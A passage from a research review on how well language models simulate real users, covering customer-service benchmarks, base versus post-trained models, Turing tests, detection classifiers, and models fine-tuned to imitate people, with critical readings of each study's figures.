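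Some of the models' scores are close to those of a trivial rule. For actions such as likes, the researchers used the F1 score, which is high only if a model predicts most of the actions that happened and few that didn't. A rule that predicts every possible action on every video would score about 16. Qwen3-235B scored 18, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33 and the annotators scored 50.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the models used information about each person by removing the user's history or replacing it with someone else's. They measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to an action that happened than to one that didn't, where guessing gives 0.5. Qwen3-235B scored 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 with none and 0.49 with another person's. A second Qwen model gave similar results. The models were therefore using individual information, and age, gender and the other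 profile details were almost useless without the user's history.

Even with their own histories, the simulated users were too alike. Chen and colleagues described each user by how often they performed each of 19 actions. For real users, the typical distance between two parts of one user's record was about 0.29 times the typical distance between two different users. For simulated users it was 0.7 to 0.87 times, so they were hard to tell apart. Some convergence is unavoidable, as with digital twins, but simulated users this similar would be a poor test of a system meant to adapt to each user.

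Chen and colleagues attribute the simulated users' politeness to alignment training and their sameness to generic patterns learned in pretraining. Both explanations are possible, but they tested no base models, so their data can't separate the two causes.

### Which real users?

A simulator may also resemble some groups of people more than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, the agent completed 50% of the 18 tasks with simulated customers, because the researchers had chosen the tasks to give that average. With people, the results varied:

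| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The calibration errors, in percentage points, show that the simulator predicted the agent's performance much more accurately for the first group than for the second. The difference in success between the two American groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The researchers recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the study can't separate dialect from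 other differences between the groups. The differences between countries were too small to rule out chance.

Politeness can't account for the gap between the two American groups, who used polite words in 19.1% and 19.7% of their turns and wrote messages of nearly the same length. The agent chose the right action but got its details wrong in 39.0% of tasks for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for the other group. A simulator with a realistic level of politeness could therefore still misrepresent how well an agent serves different customers.

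Some of the calibration error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs. On tasks where it failed all five, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. But an agent with a 30% chance of success fails five times in a row about one time in six, so some of these tasks were probably easier than the five runs suggested, and the agent would have done better in new simulated runs too. Task selection doesn't explain the opposite error on tasks with three simulated successes out of five, where the agent succeeded with only 39.0% of participants. However, there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could make a large difference.

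### Easier tests and kinder ratings

Developers use simulated customers mainly to find out how well an agent will work. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who supply all the details at once and cooperate when the agent makes mistakes.

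That explanation is plausible, but the size of the effect doesn't depend directly on how unrealistic a simulator sounds. GPT-4o was polite in half of its turns and scored only 31.5 for communication style, yet its calibration error was 0.096, close to the 0.081 between groups of people. In *Lost in Simulation*, telling the simulator to use polite words sparingly lowered the agent's success rate from 50.0% to 46.7%, which is within the normal variation between runs. Politeness may be the most visible difference, but the agent's success may depend more on how clearly and completely customers explain what they want.

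An analysis of failed conversations supports this. The researchers behind *Lost in Simulation* read 45 failures with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and decided who was responsible:

| Source of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Real users misunderstood instructions, or followed only part of them, more often than simulated users did. A developer who tests only with simulated customers would therefore spend too much effort on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping it handle confused customers. Some of the confusion may come from the experiment, since a participant can misread a written task in a way that a customer with a real order wouldn't.

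An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. On all 115 shop tasks, the same GPT-4o agent had a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that changed simulators could mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in its agent.

Simulators also give more favorable ratings. After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked the participant to rate the agent, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversation. GPT-5.1's average rating was 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. But it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. The participants had also taken part in the conversation and seen some of the agent's intermediate steps, which a few of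 them found wordy, so a person who only read the transcript might also have given higher ratings.

The benchmark checks success automatically by comparing the final database with the expected result, and the results often differ from people's judgments. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The success rates above therefore measure how often the agent reached the expected result, not how often it satisfied the customer.

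### Base models in the same conversations

None of these studies tested a base model, so they can't show what caused the differences. Kang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of the same models by having them write the next message in real conversations. The conversations came from Reddit discussions, two sets of chats between people and AI assistants (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), and two sets of task-oriented conversations between people (MultiWOZ and DialOp). Each model wrote eight possible versions of each message.

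The full results cover six pairs of models on all five collections, which gives 30 comparisons for most measures. Only MultiWOZ had the labels needed to compare dialogue acts, which are what a turn does, such as giving information, making a request or saying thanks.

| | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the real reply | 30 | 0 |
| Similarity to human replies (MAUVE) | 28 | 2 |
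| Variety among the eight replies | 30 | 0 |
| Mix of dialogue acts, single turns | 3 | 3 |
| Sequences of three dialogue acts | 4 | 2 |

The evidence is strong for the wording of replies but weak for their function. Both post-trained Qwen2.5 models matched people's dialogue acts better than their base versions, and they are also the two exceptions on MAUVE. A simulated customer may phrase a request unnaturally but still make it at about the right moment.

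The size of the loss varied between developers. The next table gives results for Reddit. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and a value of 13 means the text was as hard to predict as a choice among 13 equally likely word fragments. The last column estimates how many of the eight replies differed in meaning.

| | Perplexity, human replies | Perplexity, own replies | MAUVE | Distinct replies |
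|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 | 6.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B, post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, post-trained | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 | 3.3 |

The post-trained Qwen3 model assigned very high probability to its own replies and very low probability to people's, as an overconfident simulator would. Post-training harmed Mistral Small's imitation of people far less, so a large decline isn't inevitable.

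The base models predicted their own Reddit replies noticeably less well than people's, although Kang and colleagues describe them as close to passing their test of equal predictability. On WildChat, the perplexity of the Mistral base model was 9.0 for its own messages and 3.6 for people's. On Reddit, the post-trained Mistral was better balanced by this test than its base version, at 10.4 and 13.4. The base models may predict their own text less well because they sometimes generate an odd word and then have to continue from it. Some of the human conversations may also have been in the training data, which would make them look unusually predictable.

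The results on variety also lack a human baseline. Each real conversation has only one human reply at each point, so nobody knows how many distinct replies eight people would have given. The base models' replies were more varied in every comparison, but some of that variety may be noise.

Base models matched real users less closely in the conversations that most resemble customer service. Their MAUVE scores were 0.96 to 0.97 on Reddit, but 0.62 to 0.71 on MultiWOZ, where people book restaurants and trains, and 0.46 to 0.64 on DialOp, where they plan a trip. MultiWOZ and DialOp contain fewer conversations, which may have lowered their scores.

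DialOp provides the most useful link to the τ-bench studies. Each person planning a trip had a private list of preferences to share with the other speaker. In one conversation, the first speaker asked, "Hi, how are you doing today?" The real person and the base model both said they were fine and thanked the speaker. The post-trained model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating that were careful about COVID. Overall, post-trained models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per message, compared with about one for both base models and people. Another language model counted the preferences, and it may have missed some that base models had paraphrased. Even so, this is direct evidence that post-training makes simulated users reveal too much too soon, one of the habits that Zhou and colleagues blame for making tests too easy.

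### How much does post-training explain?

Kang and colleagues go further and claim that most known failures of simulation come from post-training. They describe four of the five obstacles listed by Anthis and colleagues (lack of diversity, bias, sycophancy and alienness) as "direct and expected consequences of post-training" that pretrained models don't share.

The claim is best supported for diversity, where the results are consistent across all the models and conversations. It fails for bias, because the survey studies found that base models already matched some groups poorly. Kang and colleagues themselves note that base models reflect the people and habits that dominate the web.

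They didn't measure sycophancy. Yao and colleagues' tests of open checkpoints support the claim, but the models in those tests were answering as assistants, not playing customers. The measures don't address alienness either, since none examines how a model arrives at its replies. Kang and colleagues also say that both kinds of model struggle to hide knowledge that the person they are imitating wouldn't have, so excessive knowledge isn't only a product of post-training.

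Politeness is the clearest difference between simulated and real customers, and there is a good theoretical reason to expect that preference training causes it. But no one in these studies counted polite words in base models' messages. Anyone with the replies that Kang and colleagues collected could count them in an afternoon, though the result would show the effect of post-training as a whole, not of preference training alone.

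It is also unclear whether a base model could play a customer for a whole conversation. Kang and colleagues replaced single messages in real conversations, so a strange reply couldn't affect later ones. They acknowledge that base models sometimes wander off topic and lose track of what the person wants. In one WildChat example, an assistant had just described what it was, and a base model playing the user replied, "How can we make you the me?" They propose having a post-trained model choose among a base model's replies. A τ-bench customer has to keep to a goal for many turns. If a base model drifted from the goal, the agent would fail more often, and its success rate might move closer to the human figure for the wrong reason. Zhou and colleagues suspect a similar problem in the four specialised simulators they tested, which all gave success rates below the human one, apparently because they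 followed the task instructions poorly.

### Assistants trained on simulated users

Developers also use simulated users to train assistants, so an unrealistic simulator could affect the finished assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulators. They kept everything else the same, including the language models that scored each conversation and supplied the reward.

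The two main simulators came from the same post-trained model, Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers prompted one to play a user with a certain goal and fine-tuned the other on real users' messages from WildChat. Then 283 people each worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side, and chose the better reply for at least five turns. The researchers also ran WildBench, a test in which language models judge replies to real users' requests.

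| | Chosen by people | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-player, against original assistant | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against original assistant | 58.1% | 68.4% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-player | 57.3% | 63.9% |

People did not noticeably prefer the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the original assistant. They had a modest but clear preference for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the original. These choices are better evidence than the WildBench results, because WildBench draws its requests from the same source as the fine-tuned simulator's training data. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest for creative writing and absent for mathematics and coding, where a good answer depends less on understanding what the user wants.

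A developer who tested the first assistant only with its own simulator would have missed the problem. Its score with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 during training, but it scored 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator. The second assistant, which was trained with the fine-tuned simulator, scored 82.5 with that simulator and 88.7 with the role-playing one, which wasn't used in its training. Testing an assistant with several different simulators is therefore an inexpensive way to catch this kind of overfitting, although it can't replace a test with people.

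On WildBench, using a larger role-playing model did not significantly improve the assistants trained with it, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator did. Assistants satisfied 60.7% of the judges' criteria when the fine-tuned simulator had 7 billion parameters and 64.8% when it had 32 billion. Greater general ability seems to help a simulator only when it is trained to imitate real users.

Suh and colleagues tested small assistants, and their tests with people covered only writing tasks, so the benefit may differ for larger assistants or customer service. Their experiment also doesn't compare base models with post-trained ones, because both simulators started from a post-trained model. It does show that a post-trained model can still become a useful simulator, since further training on real users' messages produced an assistant that people preferred.

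## Whether people and classifiers can tell the difference

Comparisons of simulated and real users usually start with a list of things to count, such as polite words or short turns. Another approach is to mix human and model text and ask a person or a program to sort them. The judge can use any difference, including ones that researchers wouldn't have thought to count. But if one judge can't tell the texts apart, another judge might, because judges vary in what they check and how much text they see.

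### The three-party Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and then decides which is the person. The interrogator has to pick one, so a perfect imitation would be picked in half of the games. If there were only one witness, an interrogator could call everyone human.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as human witness. The 1,023 games lasted up to five minutes each, with a median of eight messages. Some models got only a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.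 Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak imitation.

| Interrogator picked the machine as the human | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | |
| GPT-5, persona | | | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | |
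| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, the persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and Llama's from 38% to 56%. The 15-minute games were part of a later replication with 205 new participants, who correctly identified the human more often against Llama and ELIZA than the Prolific participants had in the shorter games. They were still right in fewer than half of their games against GPT-5 or Llama.

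A perfect copy of the participants would win half of its games on average, as people drawn from the same pool would against each other. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have identified it correctly in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so a model could be like an unusually convincing person. That is a fair defence of a single character, but the win rate still shows that GPT-4.5 was not behaving like a typical participant. It played the same young, slang-using character every time, while the Prolific participants had an average age of 39.

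Interrogators mostly made small talk (61% of games) or asked about opinions, feelings and experiences (50%). The reasons they gave most often for their verdicts were the witness's writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). Their verdicts were more accurate when they based them on a witness's lack of knowledge. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of people and machines.

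The airline example shows how much that idea can matter. After reward training with β = 1, 78% of simulated customers are patient, 17% curt and 4% angry, compared with 50%, 30% and 20% of real ones. Suppose a judge sees one real and one simulated reply, assumes the ruder one is human, and guesses when they are equally rude. This judge picks the real customer 65% of the time. A judge who assumes the more courteous reply is human picks the simulated customer 65% of the time. With equal numbers of both judges, the simulated customer would be picked as human exactly half the time, so the simulator would pass even though its replies are badly skewed toward patience.

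### Newer models and other judges

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has less training text than English and a wide gap between its formal and colloquial forms. They ran 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes with ChatGPT 5.2. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. This doesn't rule out a moderate ability to spot the model, because with so few games, judges who are right about twice as often as wrong in the long run could still produce this result by chance.

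Judges did worst when they relied on language, such as colloquial word forms or a missing comma. Their wrong verdicts then exceeded their right ones by 35 percentage points. Colloquial language is an obvious thing for a model to imitate when prompted to. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes.

ChatGPT 5.2 had also written that prompt itself, from the instructions given to the human players. The researchers added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the human ones. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego news release about the earlier study, Bergen suggested that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. The Finnish result suggests that a newer model can work out much of this itself.

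Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more strictly in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for the human. They call claims that a model has passed the test premature. Their result is compatible with Jones and Bergen's, because GPT-4 is older than the models that passed, and its successor GPT-4o also did badly without a persona in Jones and Bergen's study.

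### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples instead of relying on a judge's expectations. Researchers collect equal numbers of human and model texts, label them, and train a program to predict the label. They then test it on texts it hasn't seen. An accuracy of 50% means it found nothing that helps tell the two apart.

The best possible classifier assigns each text to whichever source is more likely to have written it, and its accuracy is

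½ · (1 + TVD)

where TVD is the total variation distance between the two sources. For the airline simulator after reward training, the distance between the shares of the three kinds of reply is 0.284, so no program that sees only the kind of reply, one at a time, can be right more than 64% of the time. The formula also works in reverse. An accuracy of 85% on a large test set implies a distance of at least 0.70. That distance covers every detail of wording, however, so it can be large even when the shares of patient and angry customers are right.

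In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, to tell these replies from human ones. When the models had only a description of the user, BERT was at least 85% accurate. Adding examples of the user's replies, relevant earlier posts and sometimes fine-tuning made the models harder to detect, and so did picking the most human-looking of 20 attempts. With all of these changes, BERT was still 70 to 80% accurate.

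Base models were generally harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones, before and after these improvements. This supports the view that post-training makes text less human, but only Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were tested in both forms, and most of the nine models had 4 to 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B, the one large model, was no harder to detect than the small ones.

To find out how the models' replies differed from people's, Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on features that people can interpret. Toxicity was important on all three platforms for nearly every model, including base models, so post-training can't be the only reason for the difference. Hashtags and emojis were important on X, and word count on Bluesky and Reddit. Some of the difference in length may come from the prompt, which asked for one-sentence replies. After the improvements, average word length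 became the most useful feature, while the use of positive or negative emotion words remained among the hardest differences to remove.

### Sounding human and saying the same thing

Pagan and colleagues also measured whether a simulated reply meant the same as the one the user really wrote. They converted both replies into lists of numbers and calculated their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. They then compared two ways of choosing among 20 attempts:

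| Median similarity to the real reply | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User description only | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Best set-up, attempt closest in meaning | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Best set-up, attempt that looked most human | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

They conclude that sounding human and matching the person's meaning are competing goals, but the choices among 20 attempts suggest the two are closer to unrelated. Both methods picked the same attempt 5 to 10% of the time. Unrelated methods would agree 5% of the time, and if the goals conflicted, agreement should be rarer than that.

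The previous step gives better evidence of a conflict. Moving from a user description to the set-up that was hardest to detect lowered the median similarity on all three platforms, for example from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit. This drop may not be a loss of accuracy, because a bland reply on the topic of the post could be moderately similar to almost anything a person might say, while a livelier reply is either very similar or not similar at all. It would help to know how similar two real users' replies to the same post are.

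A working simulator also can't achieve the figures in the middle row, because they depend on choosing the attempt closest to the real reply, and the real reply isn't available when a simulation is needed.

### Why the tests disagree

A persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate with human judges, but user descriptions barely affected how well the BERT classifier detected model replies, and sometimes made detection easier. The persona prompt asked for a specific slangy style, while the user descriptions summarised a user's interests and habits. The human judges also had much less to go on, since each compared two witnesses in a five-minute chat, whereas BERT was trained on thousands of labelled replies before the test.

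Suppose an airline simulator always writes patient replies. Half of real customers are patient, so a judge who reads one exchange has no reason for suspicion. A classifier trained on many exchanges can learn that patient replies are more often simulated. If it labels every patient reply as simulated and all others as real, it is right 75% of the time on an even mix of the two. Someone who read ten replies from each source could usually tell them apart without a classifier, because ten real customers are all patient only about once in a thousand times. Kang and colleagues make the same point about simulated users, which can look reasonable one at a time and still be a poor model of a population. Tests on whole collections of text, such as MAUVE, can therefore find sameness that someone reading a single exchange would miss.

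The advantage comes from the training examples, not from using a machine as the judge. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested whether nine AI models could tell if speakers in recorded dialogues were human, without training them on such recordings. The models were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people.

Passing the classifier's test wouldn't establish accuracy either. The BERT test didn't measure whether replies suited the post, so real replies shuffled among the posts would pass even though most would answer the wrong post. A simulator could also fail the test and still be useful. If it produced patient, curt and angry replies in exactly the right proportions but never made a typing error, it would be easy to detect but ideal for estimating those proportions.

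### Strangers and friends

The clearest evidence that plausibility and accuracy differ comes from imitations of one person. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several simulators from about ten years of a volunteer's private messages. For each of 60 questions, judges ranked the simulated replies and the volunteer's own reply by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and the other five were strangers who had read a short profile.

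Friends ranked the real reply first more often than any simulated one. Strangers preferred one simulator's replies to the real ones, though friends found that simulator among the least convincing. It looked up relevant old messages but was not fine-tuned on them. Asked whether big cities or small ones appealed more, the volunteer chose big cities and gave a reason. The simulator leaned towards big cities but added that it sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town. A stranger couldn't know that the volunteer wouldn't hedge like that. With 12 judges and one volunteer, the size of the gap is uncertain, but the strangers' verdicts were clearly a poor guide to accuracy.

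In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), friends and colleagues of one of the researchers chatted with the researcher and with a model built from a similar archive. They picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, which is not significantly better than guessing. But with only 20 rounds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 82%, so the result doesn't show that they can't tell the difference.

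A judge's belief that a speaker is human therefore shows that the text lacked whatever that judge associates with machines. This matters a great deal to anyone worried about fraud or fake companions, but it gives a pollster almost no information about whether the simulated person's vote, patience or taste in cities is accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) similarly distinguishes seeming generically human to strangers in a short chat from matching a particular person.

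Ratings of how human a text sounds may also partly measure whether readers agree with it. In the experiments in *A moral Turing test*, people judged justifications for moral and other choices, and they agreed less with those they believed an AI had written, whoever the real author was. They may have rated text lower because it seemed artificial, or attributed arguments to AI because they disliked them.

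### Do raters reward human-like text?

If raters preferred text that sounds human, preference training would at least push a model's style in the right direction. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, found that they slightly prefer the opposite. Their score uses GPT-2, an early language model, to compare how probable a text s is after different openings:

HumT(s) = log( P("He said" or "She said", then s) / P("It said", then s) )

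A greeting scores high and computer code scores low. The five preference datasets examined pair preferred responses with rejected ones, and in all five the preferred responses had lower average scores. The largest difference was only 4%, in PRISM, a dataset with many questions about values. Greetings were an exception, but not a statistically significant one.

People's own answers scored higher than models' answers to the same questions, so a preference for lower scores pushes models further from human writing. When Cheng and colleagues applied DPO to an already post-trained Llama 3 8B, using 500 preference pairs they hadn't selected for tone, its average score fell. A version trained on pairs chosen to reduce human-like tone scored lower still, and raters liked its responses about as much as the original's (40% against 36%, with the rest undecided).

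Some raters found the original model friendlier. Others said the less human-like responses got to the point faster, or objected to a chatbot claiming to be sorry. Raters may have preferred the less human-like responses partly for their brevity and honesty. The score measures only tone, not whether a text contains the opinions or mistakes that a person's would.

The preferred responses were also less warm by a related measure. This complicates the simplest explanation of positivity bias, that simulated customers are polite because raters like pleasantries. Their politeness could instead come from the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, or from raters' preference for agreement rather than warmth, which Sharma and colleagues had found. But these raters were judging an assistant, and someone who dislikes an apology from a chatbot might find the same apology natural from a customer.

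## Attempts to make models imitate more closely

Post-training usually makes models worse at predicting people, but most post-training rewards something other than prediction. Researchers can test whether the training itself or the reward causes this by using the same methods to train models to imitate people. Accuracy should rise if the reward is the cause and fall further if the training itself is.

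### Training on recorded choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. The model assigns a probability to every next word in a transcript, but training lowers the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of only the words that record what the participant did. The researchers left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained added ones equal to 0.15% of the total. One pass through the data took about five days on a single processor.

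If the airline simulator with 78% patient, 17% curt and 4% angry replies went through this training, each angry customer in the data would add 3.16 nats to its loss and each patient one 0.24. Training would therefore raise the share of angry replies until it reached 20%.

Centaur predicted people better than the original Llama in every experiment, and better than specialised psychological models in all but one. These are average scores on participants and tasks outside its training data:

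| NLL, lower is better | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | |

The improvement in the top row means that the typical probability given to a participant's real choice rose from 56% to 64%. When Binz and colleagues later tested Centaur on new tasks from Psych-201, the average gain (d = 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10) was more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning. Centaur also kept its scores on standard machine-learning benchmarks, so a model can predict people better without losing general ability. But the weak results of digital twins built on Centaur show that its gains don't extend to every kind of prediction.

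A model can predict the next choice well without modelling how people think. Someone who has chosen the left-hand option nine times will probably choose it again, and a program that only continues patterns would predict that correctly. Pattern-matching explains the results of two further tests less fully. In one, Centaur took part in three experiments by itself, with only its own earlier choices to continue. In a task that involved choosing between two sources of reward, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar option about as much as they did. In another task, some of its simulated participants planned ahead, some repeated choices that had been rewarded, and others mixed the two, as people do.

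The other test used economic games in which the choices came either from people or from artificial agents with matching statistics. Centaur predicted 64% of the human choices but only 35% of the artificial ones. A model that could continue any regular pattern should have done about equally well on both. These tests don't show that Centaur reaches its choices the way people do, since a model could learn the typical results of exploration or planning from ten million examples without exploring or planning as people do.

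Fine-tuning on survey answers can restore much of the accuracy lost in post-training, at least when accuracy is measured from the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters. In the 2025 study by Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, the chat version of Llama 2 7B started far behind the base version on the Pew questions, but fine-tuning brought it almost level.

### Training on users' messages

A model that plays a user has to write whole messages, and the number of possible messages is practically unlimited. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM to write the user's side of conversations, using 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT from WildChat. GPT-4o first summarised what each user wanted in general terms. UserLM then learned to predict the user's first message from that summary, and each later message from the summary and the conversation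 so far. It also learned to predict a marker that ends the conversation.

The researchers gave the simulator a summary of the overall goal and left it to fill in the details. Without a summary, they could not steer the simulator towards a task. When the summary contained everything the user would say, the simulator just repeated it.

| | GPT-4o playing a user | UserLM-8B | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
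| Variety of words in opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Detector's estimate that the text is human | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Stays in the user's role | 39% | 94% | |
| Ends the conversation when the user did (F1) | 1.4 | 63.5 | |

UserLM-8B also had a perplexity of 7.4 on real users' messages from PRISM, a dataset it hadn't trained on. The post-trained Llama 3 8B scored 36.3 and the base version 40.9. The post-trained model's advantage over the base version conflicts with the results of Kang and colleagues, whose base models always predicted real messages better than post-trained ones. Naous and colleagues had picked the post-trained models' prompt for its low perplexity, which may explain part of the difference. The conflict is another sign that comparisons between chatbots and base models without further training depend on the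 prompt.

The comparison of starting points is more informative, because both models received the same fine-tuning. An 8-billion-parameter simulator that started from the post-trained Llama reached a perplexity of 27.3 on PRISM. The one that started from the base model reached 14.9 when it wasn't told the user's goal, and 7.4 when it was. Fine-tuning nearly erased the effects of earlier post-training on survey answers, but it didn't do so here. To answer a survey question, a model only needs the right probabilities for a few letters, whereas to imitate a user's messages it has to relearn many habits of wording.

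Naous and colleagues then had simulated users ask GPT-4o to solve 65 mathematics and programming problems. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when it also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They present the lower figure as more realistic, but no real users attempted the same problems, so the score with real users is unknown. UserLM-8B passed on about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often invented requirements, such as a ban on Python's built-in minimum function. Real users do leave things out and change their minds, but a weak simulator that lost track of the task would produce the same drop in score.

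### Training on what the reply expresses

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HumanLM* that copying people's words teaches a model the wrong thing. A commenter may express disagreement sarcastically one day and bluntly the next, and a model trained on the exact words may pick up surface features such as emojis and miss the disagreement. Their model, which starts from Qwen3-8B, learns to describe the person's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and manner of communicating before it replies. GPT-5-mini scores how well these descriptions fit the person's real reply, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring descriptions more likely. Training also rewards full replies that make the same points as the real one.

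The researchers tested HumanLM on news comments, book reviews, emails and other texts by 26,000 people, and a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the results. HumanLM's replies scored 13.2 out of 100 for agreement with the people's real replies. The original Qwen3-8B scored 9.5, and a version fine-tuned on the real replies scored 6.5.

The measure that gave ordinary fine-tuning a low score penalises realistic variety, as accuracy did with the airline simulators. A model trained on real replies reproduces their variety, so any one of its replies will often express a different view from the real person's. This can't fully explain the low score, since Wu and colleagues also found the fine-tuned model's replies too long.

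The HumanLM paper's test with people is more convincing. Each of 111 participants wrote a reply to a Reddit post and then rated three simulated versions of it for similarity. HumanLM's version came first for 41.4% of them, compared with 30.6% for the original model with reasoning and 27.9% for a model rewarded only for its final replies. Participants know what they meant, so they are better judges of similarity than strangers. But the test left out the ordinary fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show that rewarding stance and emotion works better than imitating words.

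### Why these models did badly as customers

Zhou and colleagues ran both models on their customer-service tasks. Neither matched people as well as Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary post-trained model of similar size:

| | UserLM-8B | HumanLM | Qwen2.5-7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 30.8 | 30.1 | 35.2 | 87.4 |
| Sharing information | 50.8 | 19.5 | 70.9 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 56.8 | 38.5 | 75.4 | 88.0 |
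| Reactions to errors | 80.0 | 50.7 | 74.8 | 93.5 |
| Ratings of the agent | 67.4 | 61.6 | 73.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 62.0 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 92.7 |

Zhou and colleagues blame poor instruction-following, which is plausible given how UserLM was trained. It learned from one general goal per conversation, but a τ-bench customer gets a page of names, order numbers and conditions. UserLM averaged 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, per turn, while people averaged 2.6. Naous and colleagues had seen similar repetition when they put too much detail in the goal. UserLM's one good score was for reactions to errors, which depend less on the instructions.

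The test differed even more from HumanLM's training. Zhou and colleagues used the version trained on Reddit comments about family conflicts and other personal problems. These comments give opinions to strangers, and would not teach a model to provide a postcode when an agent asks for it. The index also includes a survey about the agent, which neither model had learned to fill in.

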